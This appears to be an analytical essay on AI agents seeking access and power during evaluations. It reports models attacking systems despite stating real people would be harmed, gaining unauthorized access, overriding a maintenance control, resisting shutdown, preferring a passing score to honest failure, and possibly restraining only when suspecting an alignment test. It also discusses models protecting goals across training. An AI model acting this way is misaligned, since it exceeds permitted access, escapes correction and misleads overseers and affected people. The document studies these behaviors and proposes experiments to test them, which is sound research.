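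The gap between what a model says and what it does also makes behavioral coherence harder to measure. Mythos 5 acted consistently in the replays, attacking every time until told not to, but its answers to questions would lead us to expect different behavior. A coherence score based on answers, like those discussed earlier, could therefore miss the preferences that matter when the model is working on a long task.

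Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven tested, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing its alignment. If so, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act without that suspicion.

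Serious incidents nevertheless appear to be rare in Anthropic's own records. Its 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, all during cybersecurity tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. But the search looked for signs of internet access, so it counted only cases where models reached real systems and can't show how often they would have tried. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and could not identify a single cause in its training.

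### A goal that outlasts the task

In all these cases, the agent was trying to finish a task or pass a test. Evidence of a goal that outlasts the task would have to come from other behavior. An example might be a model in training that reasons, without prompting, that its present answers will affect future models, and tries to protect goals it believes its developers want.

A habit of completing tasks wouldn't explain this, because the model would have to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the current task. But the model might also write this reasoning because it has read about AI systems protecting their goals, so the reasoning alone wouldn't show that it has a lasting goal.

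We would learn more by changing what the model believes about training. A model protecting a goal should behave differently on two tasks if it believes that its answers on only one of them will affect future models. A model repeating familiar ideas might mention training in both tasks without changing its answers.

### Task, learned goal or habit

Most of this conduct is best explained as agents seeking access or resources to succeed at their current tasks. They used shortcuts far more when these were useful, stopped resisting shutdown when instructions became clear, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about a score. In the Gemini follow-up, some agents overrode a maintenance control, finished the software update, and then restored the control. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have left the override in place, although removing it may also have made the final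 report look better.

The prompt need not have supplied the whole motive. Most prompts had set limits that the agents ignored, and the OpenAI agents preferred a passing score to an honest failure. Training may have given these models a general tendency to keep going until something counts as success. This tendency would be a learned goal if the models chose actions by predicting what would succeed, and a habit if a blocked route simply triggered a search for another. The Hugging Face agents' use of new information favors a learned goal for at least some of them. The evidence on Mythos 5 is consistent with either explanation.

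The conduct was most common when agents had no permitted way to succeed, as in the blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, the impossible tasks in ExploitGym and the faulty challenges in the UK. When the official route was open, the ten models in *Instrumental Choices* took a clearly forbidden shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (about 2%). We therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how often agents seek power in ordinary work. But companies sometimes assign impossible tasks by mistake, and an agent that runs thousands of tasks will eventually get one.

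Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown during a mathematics exercise is weak evidence of what an agent would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, and an agent might care about the people involved. The replays weaken the case for expecting such care, since most of the models continued despite evidence of harm to a real person. But harming one project to solve a challenge is very different from disempowering humanity.

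A better test would give the server agent a fault that it can't repair with its restricted rights, and leave the administrator's password where the agent can find it. In half the runs, the agent could learn from the server's documentation that administrator rights wouldn't help either. If it took the password equally often in both halves, habit would be the better explanation. If it took the password only when the rights would help, the experimenters could check whether it did the same on unrelated tasks and whether it kept the access after the work was done.
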